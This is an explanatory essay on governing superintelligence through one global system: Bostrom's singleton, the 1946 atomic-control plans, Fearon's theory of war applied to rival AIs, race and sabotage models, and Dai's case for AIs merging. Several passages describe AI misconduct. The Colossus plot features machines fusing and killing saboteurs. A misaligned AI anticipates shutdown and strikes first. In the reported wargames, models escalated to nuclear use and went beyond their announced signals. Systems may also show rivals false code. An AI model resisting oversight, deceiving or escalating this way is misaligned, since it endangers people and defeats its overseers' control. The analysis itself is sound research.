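# A single superintelligent system under a global body, and the risk of conflict between rival systems

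## The idea of one system for the whole world

Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed that the world should build only one superintelligent system, controlled by an international body. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Part of the proposal's appeal is that a single system would have no rival to fight, and no government would need to fear that another country's system would become more powerful than its own. Critics reply that rival systems would bargain or merge, that nobody could enforce such a monopoly, or that one system serving everyone would be too dangerous to govern. The dispute depends on whether rival superintelligent systems would fight, whether they would merge if they preferred not to fight, and whether any institution could govern a single system on behalf of the whole world.

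### Basic terms

Researchers often define superintelligence by comparison with a nearer milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, place superintelligence far beyond that, perhaps as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. They think it could follow AGI quickly, because AI that does AI research can help to produce better AI, which then does the research better still. The field calls this loop an intelligence explosion. Sceptics answer that new ideas must still pass through procurement and production, which would slow the process down. If the loop runs fast, whoever enters it first might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else,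 but several developers may well reach superintelligence at about the same time if it runs slowly.

The slower course would produce rival systems, meaning two or more very capable AIs with different goals or different controllers. No system could overrule the others. States or companies might control them, or humans might have lost control of them.

That could happen through misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals other than those its makers or overseers intended. Designers may specify the wrong objective, as Rendall and colleagues explain, and the system may then pursue what they wrote even if it can work out what they meant. Training can also go wrong less visibly. Reinforcement learning, a standard training method, strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour. A system might therefore behave well throughout training and quite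 differently once in use. It need not be malicious to be dangerous. The physicist Stephen Hawking compared the danger to an engineer on a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill despite having nothing against ants.

Theorists often describe an AI's goals with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. The system chooses the action with the highest expected utility, calculated by multiplying each possible outcome's number by its probability and adding the results. Suppose a system scores control of all the world's computer chips at 100, control of half at 60 and control of none at 0. A fight with even odds of winning everything or losing everything has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, so the system prefers a guaranteed half. If it scored half the chips at 40, it would prefer the fight. Today's leading AI systems don't contain an explicit utility function,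 and a superintelligence might not either, but this idealisation makes arguments about conflict and bargaining exact enough to check.

Some proposals would make the single system an oracle, an AI built only to answer questions and not to act in the world. An oracle might describe a drug for a disease, but people would have to make the drug and run the trials.

### Bostrom's singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the general concept behind these proposals in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). He borrowed the term from set theory, where a singleton is a set with one member, and applied it to a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". By definition, this agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

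World government is the obvious example of a singleton, and Bostrom counts both a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship. A superintelligent machine would also qualify if nothing else could threaten it or thwart its plans. A world with no central organ could qualify too. If every advanced culture came to hold the same fundamental values, the cultures and their shared values would together make up the agency. Alternatively, a moral code that tells its followers to favour one another might spread. Once enough people follow it and can check who else does, holdouts gain by joining, until the code coordinates everyone. A government of the whole Earth, however, would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

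The definition doesn't specify how a singleton is organized internally. A singleton could contain many different agents with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton could enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and stay almost invisible in daily life.

Bostrom argues that all these forms can solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would do better if all held back but anyone who held back alone would lose out. His first example is arms races, which are costly even when they do not end in war. His second is a race to colonise space. The economist Robin Hanson had modelled such a race in 1998, and Bostrom takes the model to predict that competing colonisers would burn up the common resources of space unless a singleton restrained them.

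His third case is extreme inequality. One state, group or individual might obtain superintelligence or some comparable technology first, then use it to harm everyone else or seize enormous resources. Bostrom concedes that the winner might itself become a singleton, so he claims only that a singleton created beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. The last case is evolution. Competition favours whatever reproduces or spreads best, and he sees no firm reason to expect the results always to be desirable. A singleton could change which traits succeed.

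All four arguments concern what a singleton could do and do not establish that any particular one would do it. Bostrom accepts that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, with drawbacks of their own. He still thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form one. His historical evidence is a long trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. This trend only weakly supports the final step to a singleton, which nobody has taken. Bostrom's examples of the most ambitious attempts, the League of Nations and the United Nations, each grew out of a world war, and both left states in charge.

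### The 1946 plans for atomic energy

The nearest precedent for a world monopoly on a dangerous technology dates from 1946. That January, the United Nations authorised an Atomic Energy Commission, and the United States, then the only country with the bomb, needed a policy to present to it. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired the committee responsible. Five consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, did most of the work under David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency. After seven weeks, they recommended an international Atomic Development Authority in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

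The Authority would have owned or leased the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium and run all the mines and refineries. It would also have built and operated the reactors and separation plants that could make material for bombs, including the American ones at Hanford and Oak Ridge. It would have done research on atomic explosives too, so that it would be the first to know if a discovery changed which work was safe and which was dangerous. Nations could still have run research and power reactors, under licence and on fuel leased from the Authority. The consultants wanted the dangerous plants spread across countries in a strategic balance, so that no nation would gain a sudden advantage if the arrangement collapsed.

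The consultants favoured ownership, even though inspection would have required nations to give up far less sovereignty, because they thought inspection alone would fail. If nations may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine must still discover what the ore is for. Any mine outside the Authority's control would be an immediate violation if the Authority alone had the right to mine. As *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* put it, "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". The argument is strong, but it depends on the dangerous activity being large and hard to hide, as a complete bomb programme was.

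The financier Bernard Baruch, President Truman's choice as American representative, presented a stricter version to the Commission on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) kept the Authority but added fixed penalties for violators and removed the veto that let any of the five great powers block punishment in the UN Security Council. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working. Delegates received the speech warmly, but Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that many privately thought the veto clause "unrealistic".

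Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would ban atomic weapons first and work out controls afterwards. His plan kept the veto and, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), required states to destroy all existing bombs within three months of the treaty coming into force. Neither side compromised. On 30 December 1946, the Commission adopted Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to the newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet veto in the Security Council meant the vote had no effect, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb.

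Both sides had reason to argue over the order of the steps, because whoever moved first would be exposed if the other stopped halfway. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources. Moscow would have revealed its secrets early, while Washington could still have walked away having given up little. Washington feared Soviet troops in Europe and, as the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* recounts, would not surrender its atomic deterrent without adequate controls. The veto may have mattered less than the speeches suggested, because the only serious sanction against a great power that broke the agreement would have been the threat of war, whatever the voting rules.

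Better drafting probably would not have saved the talks. Stalin had ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko, who concluded forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. By mid-1946 the American administration had also lost hope and was negotiating for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had more than one sufficient cause.

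The report's technical basis was also weaker than it looked. It relied on "denaturing" nuclear fuel so that nobody could use it in a bomb, which is not possible. Uranium turned out to be more plentiful than experts had believed, and *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) explains that controlling the mines was no longer workable by the 1950s. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which governments founded in 1957, regulates and oversees the nuclear industry but does not own it.

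Some people want to try again with AI, including the campaigner Rufo Guerreschi, whose *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence* calls for a "Baruch Plan for AI" and a treaty process that no single power could veto at the outset. But the review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers mostly draw cautionary lessons from Baruch's failure. Zaidi and Dafoe list several differences that would make a monopoly harder this time. Private companies develop most AI, whereas states ran early atomic research. Knowledge of AI is widespread, and AI development is harder for outsiders to verify than nuclear activity. Extra nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can absorb a first strike and retaliate, while AI has no obvious plateau. However, Zaidi and Dafoe also judged in 2021 that the great powers knew more about one another than in 1946 and had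 less sharply opposed interests.

### Colossus

D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), which Joseph Sargent filmed in 1970, is an early fictional treatment of the subject. In it, the American government gives control of its nuclear arsenal to a computer sealed inside the Rocky Mountains, reasoning that an unemotional machine will make war less likely. Colossus promptly detects a Soviet counterpart called Guardian and asks for a link to it, and both governments agree. The machines begin with simple mathematics and are soon exchanging theories that no human can follow.

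The alarmed leaders cut the line. Each computer then launches a missile at the other's country, and the leaders restore the connection. After that, the two computers act together, and in the film Colossus announces that they have fused. Their combined arsenals point at the rest of the world. When engineers secretly try to disarm the missiles, the machine detects the sabotage and kills thousands of people in retaliation. It promises an end to war and tells its designer that humanity will come to love it.

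The story combines the fear of rival machines with the idea that they might join forces, and the two governments that built the machines against each other lose control to the combined system. But Jones made the merger easy by giving both computers much the same job, so he never has to explain how systems with different goals would settle what the joint one should pursue, or what either would accept in return for giving up its independence.

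### The position in December 2026

No global body controls any advanced AI system today. A few American and Chinese developers lead the field, although Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is yet racing for superintelligence and warn that American talk of a race could start one. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. It also reports that the agreement several executives signed with President Trump in September relies mainly on self-regulation. The United Nations has a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which every country has a voice, and a scientific panel to give them all the same evidence, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Neither can control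 anyone's AI systems. On 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The independent oversight he wants to back it would fall far short of an authority that owns the only system.

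## How rival systems could come into conflict

Writers who warn of conflict involving advanced AI describe three different kinds. States might fight over AI itself, for example if one bombed another's data centres to stop it from building a superintelligence. States might also use AI to choose targets, advise leaders or run weapons in a war about something else. Finally, AI systems might fight one another, or people, for goals of their own.

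A global monopoly would affect the three kinds of conflict differently. It would remove the main reason for states to fight over AI, provided they could agree on who controlled the single system. It would do much less to prevent wars fought with AI, because armies can use systems far weaker than the global body's. It would leave no rival superintelligences to fight each other, but a monopoly alone could not stop the remaining system from acting against its overseers.

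### Why war is a puzzle

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) starts from the fact that war is destructive, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war ends in. He sets aside irrational leaders and those who start wars whose harms fall on their citizens, and asks why two rational states, each acting as a single agent, would ever fight. These assumptions make his theory easy to apply to AI, since theorists usually imagine a superintelligence as a rational agent with no citizens to exploit.

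A common explanation for war is that no world government exists to prevent it. Fearon finds this incomplete because it explains why war is possible but not why anyone would prefer it to a deal. The same gap weakens the simplest case for a singleton, since the lack of a single authority does not on its own make rivals fight.

A numerical example shows how much room there is for a deal. Suppose A and B both want a group of chip factories worth 20 to either of them. If they fight, A wins all the factories with probability 0.9, B wins them otherwise, and each side loses 1 from the fighting. War is then worth 0.9 × 20 − 1 = 17 to A and 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 1 to B. The total is 18, which is 2 less than the factories are worth because of the losses from fighting. Any split that gives A between 17 and 19, and B the rest, is better than war for both.

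Fearon calls this the bargaining range. If the stake is worth 1, A's chance of winning a war is p, and fighting would cause losses of c_A to A and c_B to B, the range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. Its width is the sum of the two losses, so it stays open as long as fighting causes either side any loss.

The result assumes that there is one true probability that A wins, even if the sides estimate it differently, that the stake can be divided, and that neither side likes gambling for its own sake. Fearon thinks few leaders have liked it, with Hitler a possible exception, but nobody knows what appetite for risk a superintelligence would have.

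Even a system that preferred a gamble to a guaranteed share would not have to fight, because a lottery would give it the same odds without the damage. Lotteries can also settle disputes over stakes that cannot be divided. Fearon lists such stakes as his third cause of war and finds it the least convincing. His example is the Spanish throne, which only one prince could occupy. States can usually add money or other issues to a bargain, and Mafia families have apparently avoided wars by drawing lots for construction contracts. Rivals could also share control of the world's only superintelligence by merging their systems into one, although such control might seem as indivisible as a throne.

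### What happens if nobody enforces the deal

Suppose A and B draw lots for the factories instead of fighting, with A holding nine of the ten tickets. If both respect the result, the draw is worth 18 to A and 2 to B, and each is better off by the cost of the war they avoided.

Now suppose B wins the draw. A still has its whole army. Honouring the result is worth nothing to A, while attacking is worth 17, as before, so A attacks and wins nine times in ten. Between the draw and the attack, A's total chance of taking everything is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. By agreeing to the draw, B has cut its chance of keeping the factories from one in ten to one in a hundred. The draw is now worth only 0.1 to B, compared with 1 for fighting at once, so B will refuse to draw if it foresees the attack.

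Side payments have the same problem. B might surrender in return for compensation, but once A has taken over, it can take the compensation back. In both versions, the parties know each other's strength perfectly and a good bargain exists, but no one could make A keep it.

This is Fearon's commitment problem, and it is the strongest reason to think a global authority would reduce conflict. The authority need not own the only superintelligence, however, because any penalty greater than 17 for breaking the agreement would be enough to deter A.

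### What each side hides

Fearon thinks the other important cause is private information. States know more about their own weapons and resolve than others do, and they have reasons to lie about them.

Suppose A does not know whether the harm to B from a war would be 1, as before, or 3. If it is 3, war is worth 2 − 3 = −1 to B, so B would rather give up everything than fight. A can safely demand 19. If A demands all 20, it gets 20 if the harm would be 3, but if the harm would be 1, B fights and A gets a war worth 17. Demanding 20 is better on average whenever A puts the chance of the greater harm above two-thirds. A rational A may therefore accept a risk of war of nearly one in three, even though a peaceful split was available in either case.

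B could say that it would lose little by fighting, but A knows that B would say so whether or not it was true. Fearon proves for a game of this kind that talk changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war, as long as A doesn't choose its demand at random. To be believed, B has to do something it would not dare to do if it were weaker, such as mobilising its troops, and such actions can start the war they were meant to prevent. States may even fight over something minor to build a reputation that will help them in later disputes.

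Advanced AI gives states more to hide. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, noting that satellites can help a rival estimate a data centre's capacity but cannot show which algorithms it runs. Rivals know even less when developers keep their best models for internal use, though spies can recover some of this information. Rendall and colleagues add that tests of AI capability are imprecise and that one side may enter a crisis without knowing that the other has already broken into its computers. Two rivals could therefore go to war because both expect to win.

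Openness would help in many cases, but the essay concedes that a government might become more frightened and more willing to attack if it learned how far ahead its rival was.

### Promises that a stronger rival will not keep

Fearon illustrates one form of commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Repeating the game doesn't help, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate in later rounds.

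The advantage of striking first can also rule out a peaceful split of the factories. Suppose A wins with probability 0.95 if it attacks by surprise and only 0.8 if B attacks first. Attacking first is then worth 0.95 × 20 − 1 = 18 to A and 0.2 × 20 − 1 = 3 to B. To keep both from attacking, a split would have to give A at least 18 and B at least 3, which adds up to 21, and there are only 20 to share.

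Fearon doubts that this extreme case has been common. Leaders did not reason this way even in July 1914, and they had lived in peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks first-strike advantages usually narrow the bargaining range, which makes other problems harder to solve.

People and a misaligned AI could also be in the gunslingers' position. Rendall and colleagues describe people who fear that the system will gain the upper hand, and a system that expects them to shut it down. Each side might then do better by acting first, even if both would rather cooperate. A global monopoly would not remove this conflict, which can arise with only one system.

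Preventive war, in which a declining power attacks a rising one, matters more to the AI debate. Suppose A and B would each win a war today with probability 0.5, but A is about to build a superintelligence that will let it dictate terms. The stake is again worth 20, but A can hand over at most 2 of that before the shift in power. A can promise B more afterwards, but by then it will have no reason to keep that promise. A war today is worth 0.5 × 20 − 1 = 9 to B, so B attacks.

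B can reason this way without misjudging A or hating it. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect an invasion. German leaders worried about Russia's growing army in 1914 for a similar reason, although Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war.

The thing two countries are bargaining over can itself be a source of power. Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands in 1939, largely because it expected him to use them to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that neither wanted. Similarly, a country that gives up compute also gives up bargaining strength. But Fearon's analysis suggests that war over a source of power becomes likely only when even the smallest possible transfer would sharply change the military balance. That is less likely with compute than with a strategic island, because countries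 can hand over chips a few at a time.

A rising state can give away or limit some of its new strength so that its rivals don't feel they need to attack. Powers in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Europe sometimes let a rival take territory as compensation for this purpose. The leader in AI development could in principle do the same by sharing its system or capping its compute.

Fearon's theory describes what would have to go wrong for rival systems to fight, but it doesn't predict how often they will. Secrets and weak enforcement are always present in world politics, yet most disputes end peacefully. The political scientist Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

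### Whether AIs would bargain better

Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies worst-case outcomes from advanced AI, addressed these problems in a 2020 research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. Unlike governments, computer programs can read each other's code before deciding what to do, and can make their behaviour depend on what they find. This could take the place of an outside enforcer, because A could show B a program that honours the draw even when A loses.

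Anthony DiGiovanni and Clifton extended the idea to private information in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023). Their agents can promise to reveal what they know only if the other side's commitments meet their terms. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, such agents can reach outcomes that waste nothing. In the factory example, if B's war costs really were low, B could prove it without exposing itself to exploitation. A would then demand 19 instead of 20, and there would be no war.

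The proof assumes that each side can check the other's code, which is the hard part in practice. A system might show its rival one program and run another. If its goals are spread across a huge neural network, the rival may learn little even from honest disclosure. Deception may also improve as quickly as the means of detecting it. A program that can copy itself to computers around the world is harder to punish for breaking an agreement than a government with a fixed territory.

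The power to make binding promises can also cause fights. Suppose A and B are dividing a set of factories. A locks itself into accepting no fewer than 19 and B, at the same moment, locks itself into accepting no fewer than 3. Together they demand 22, which is more than there are. Both keep their commitments, and they fight over factories they could have divided in many other ways. Each has a reason to commit early, before it learns what the other is doing.

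Secrecy and weak promises might be less of a problem for superintelligences than for states, if the systems can inspect each other reliably. Sudden shifts in power could be a bigger problem, because a small lead in AI research may grow faster than a lead in tanks. Fear of a rival's breakthrough would be strongest before superintelligence arrives, when governments will still have only the bargaining tools they have now.

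### How a race raises the danger

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winning team's AI is safe equals the safety level the team chose. If the AI is unsafe, there is a disaster and everyone gets nothing.

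The outcome depends on how much the teams dislike one another's victories, called enmity in the model. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster. Suppose two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by 0.3. At full enmity, the trailing team will give up all safety for a chance to win, so the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. At half that enmity, the trailing team would rather lose to a careful rival than win recklessly, so the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

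"Racing to the Precipice" found that extra teams can increase the danger of an AI disaster and, more surprisingly, that information can too. Teams that know their exact position in the race can work out how much safety they must give up to compete. In Fearon's theory, by contrast, secrets help to cause wars. Openness about capabilities might therefore make war less likely but careless development more likely.

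A wide lead also makes the winner safer in this model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument for racing in 2024. He recommended that the United States get well ahead of China so that it could use part of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes China will not attack while the lead is growing and that Washington will want to use the lead for safety, and they see little sign that it will. In the model, teams cannot attack one another or strike a deal, and safety counts only as a disadvantage.

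Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race between the United States and China: the side that starts it may lose, it may set off a war, and both sides may lose control of what they build, in which case neither wins. They think the race could lead to war mainly through speed and fear. Competition would push armies to automate, leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis. A weaker nuclear power might also hand some launch decisions to machines, a step with a precedent in the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system.

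Fear of falling behind a rival would make the loss of control more likely. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was falling behind. The number of competitors also matters, because if each judges for itself what is safe, the least cautious may decide for everyone. A 2020 survey counted 72 projects aiming at general AI in 37 countries.

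### Preventive attack and threatened sabotage

The case for attacking a rival's AI programme follows from the preventive-war example. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* estimates a more than 50% chance that a country building superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage. No treaty could restrain that country afterwards. Its rivals might welcome a superintelligence whose owner shared the benefits, but they could not rely on a promise to share them.

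AI might give a state an advantage that existing deterrents do not cover. It might find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a missile defence that stops every missile. *Beyond MAD?* (Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy, 2018) argued that mutually assured destruction, the threat of nuclear retaliation that deterred the superpowers in the Cold War, would not be enough. A hostile state's general AI might work out how to wreck a rival's economy or take over its power grid without launching a missile.

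Fearon is more sceptical. According to Rendall and colleagues, he thinks states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spying to let rivals copy any breakthrough quickly. But a government that wrongly believed its missiles were about to become useless might still launch them.

Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that anyone would attack in time. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. Cyberattacks might not be enough, and strikes on data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. They find such strikes hard to imagine, but think they become more likely if a rival's AI is visibly and rapidly improving itself, and recall that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. A race would also make the dispute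 over Taiwan more dangerous, because China claims the island and much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from there.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that this danger could be a source of stability. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which is modelled on mutually assured destruction. States would watch each other's leading projects. If one made a bid for dominance, the others would sabotage it, starting with covert interference and moving on to open cyberattacks or strikes on data centres if necessary. No state would make the attempt, because each would expect this response. If the threat worked, it would stop any one country from winning the race, and no global body would have to be created.

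Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied with *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, asked what would have to change before the threat of sabotage could deter anyone. The sabotage has to come after a rival has done something alarming but before it has gained a decisive advantage, and nobody has agreed when that is. The important advance might be an algorithm, which satellites cannot see. A developer might also keep copies of its model at a site the saboteurs don't know about.

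Sabotage is also a weaker penalty than nuclear retaliation, which would destroy the attacker's country. Sabotage mostly sets a project back, so a state that expects it may still think the attempt worth making. A threat to bomb data centres would be more frightening but less believable, because carrying it out could start a nuclear war. The threat of sabotage might slow an open race between two governments that watch each other closely, but it looks much less effective against a secret project or a sudden breakthrough.

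### Crisis games played by language models

Nobody can yet observe how superintelligences bargain, so researchers have run wargames in which today's language models, the systems behind chatbots, control imaginary states. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published an early study of this kind in 2024. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most models in that study escalated, often suddenly, and that a few used nuclear weapons.

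Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a longer game with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and then simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the game sometimes replaced a move with a more violent one to represent an accident.

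At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives that figure for threats, but Payne reports it for use as well. All-out nuclear war occurred three times; Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through accidents. No model ever picked any of the eight options that involved giving something up. Nuclear threats and attacks made the opponent back down only about a quarter of the time.

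The models also hid their intentions. Claude usually did what it had announced while the stakes were low, but at middle levels of escalation, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost every game against the other models, mostly because it held back. When a deadline meant that holding back would lead to certain defeat, it escalated sharply and won 75% of its games.

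The game's rules did much to produce these results, although the private information, bluffing and windows of opportunity look like Fearon's theory at work. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead ended the game. One side's gain was always the other's loss. Players could not sign an agreement or divide the territory, and the game counted mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn. A model that never made a concession may just have been playing to win. The rules do not explain everything, though, because GPT-5.2 playing itself got through 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude playing itself reached nuclear use by the fourth turn.

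Models favored nuclear use far less often in a different test. Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, asked each version of every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers and making nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use, whereas its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, had reached the level of nuclear use 86% of the time in Payne's games.

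The answers were also unstable. When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions, and for 24% it mixed nuclear and non-nuclear options. Models chose a nuclear threat or attack 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in policy. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models one decision in a board game where launching was always the best move, and changed only the language of the prompt. Some recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

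This is useful evidence for governments that plan to take advice from AI in a crisis, because a system that recommends restraint one day and a nuclear threat the next, on the same facts, is a poor adviser. The games are much weaker evidence about AIs fighting for goals of their own. The models were playing characters, drawing on what people have written about strategy, and had nothing to lose themselves if their imaginary countries lost. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which tests models on situations taken from theories of war, does not claim that they behave as states or leaders would.

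The games also left out the abilities that might set superintelligences apart. Payne's players could not inspect each other's code or make binding promises. Jensen and colleagues came closest to testing whether models were interested in bargaining when they repeated a few questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice. On arms control, models chose that option in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation.

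## How two systems could merge

Two AIs that would both lose from a war could divide what they would fight over and keep trading, or they could merge into one. The computer engineer Wei Dai argued for merging in *trade or merge?*, a short message he posted to the SL4 internet mailing list on 16 July 2008.

### Dai's argument

Dai begins with two companies that could gain by working together. If they trade, they have to negotiate terms and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. These costs recur as long as they trade. A merger removes some of them but raises agency costs, because the owners of a larger company have to monitor managers and staff who have their own aims.

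Two AIs face the same choice, but merging may suit them much better. Call them A and B, with utility functions U_A and U_B. They could build a third AI that maximises

U = w_A × U_A + w_B × U_B

where the weights w_A and w_B are positive numbers that add up to 1. A and B then transfer all their information and physical assets to the new AI. It has no aims of its own beyond U, so nobody has to supervise it afterwards. A and B need to check only once, during construction, that it really will maximise U. Dai expects this to be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

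The transfer would also prevent the attack that ruined the lottery in the chip-factory example, because A would no longer have an army. This assumes that A and B can trust both the construction and the transfer, which other writers doubt.

If two AIs do better by merging than by trading, the merged AI and a third AI may also do better by merging. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a singleton, which would maximise a weighted average of all the original utility functions. The world would then have a single system at the top, even though no global body had planned it.

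Minds that are unable to hand everything over to a successor could instead rewrite themselves to maximise the same combined utility function, provided that someone could confirm they had all done it. Dai suggests a trusted third party for this. Merging might then stop with two groups left, since nobody outside them would remain to check that both had rewritten themselves.

Two systems that share a goal might count as one agent even if they remain physically separate. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) gives a simple model in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and share a utility function, and treats the pair as a single agent that chooses both numbers. But a shared goal doesn't guarantee coordination in practice. For example, two drivers who both want to avoid a crash still have to agree whether to drive on the left or the right.

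### Harsanyi's theorem

Dai's message doesn't explain why the new AI should add the two utility functions instead of, say, multiplying them. The economist John Harsanyi gave a reason in 1955. He was asking how an impartial observer should judge what is good for a society, but the mathematics also applies to a machine that serves several parties.

Harsanyi assumed that the individuals and the observer all rank lotteries by expected utility. He also assumed that the observer is indifferent between two lotteries if every individual is, and prefers one if at least one individual prefers it and none prefers the other. Economists call this the Pareto principle. From these assumptions, he proved that the observer's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions, with positive weights, plus a constant that affects no decision.

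An AI that maximises the expected product of A's and B's utilities can choose a plan that both of them like less than an available alternative. Suppose one plan gives A 10 and B nothing, another gives B 10 and A nothing, and a third gives each of them 4. A coin toss between the first two plans is worth 5 to each, so both prefer it to the third plan. But the product is 0 for each of the first two plans, and therefore for the toss, while it is 4 × 4 = 16 for the third plan, so the AI would choose the third. Maximising the expected sum avoids this mistake, because the toss scores 10 and the third plan scores 8.

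The theorem does not determine the weights. As Pivato explains in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, they are unique, apart from a common scaling factor, if each individual cares about some choice that leaves everyone else indifferent. *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) points out that the assumptions do not make the weights equal. The weights also mean little until the parties fix the units of their utility functions. If A multiplied all its utility numbers by ten, it would make the same choices, but a weight of 0.5 on U_A would count for ten times as much.

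Harsanyi thought his theorem supported utilitarianism, the view that the best policy produces the greatest total welfare. The economist Amartya Sen objected that such utility numbers represent how people choose between lotteries and need not measure how well off anyone is. That objection is serious for ethics but matters less for a merger, because A and B need only a rule that both will accept.

### Where the weights come from

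A and B have to bargain over the terms, and how much each can demand depends on what it would get if the talks failed. Theorists call these two fallback values the disagreement point. In the chip-factory example, the stake is worth 20 and the disagreement point is the expected result of a war, which is 17 for A and 1 for B.

The mathematician John Nash proposed the best-known rule for choosing a settlement in 1950. The parties should maximise the product of their gains over the disagreement point. If A receives x, B receives 20 − x, and the product is

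(x − 17) × (20 − x − 1) = (x − 17) × (19 − x).

This is 0 when x is 17 or 19 and peaks at 1 when x is 18. The Nash bargaining solution therefore gives 18 to A and 2 to B, so each is better off by 1 than after a war.

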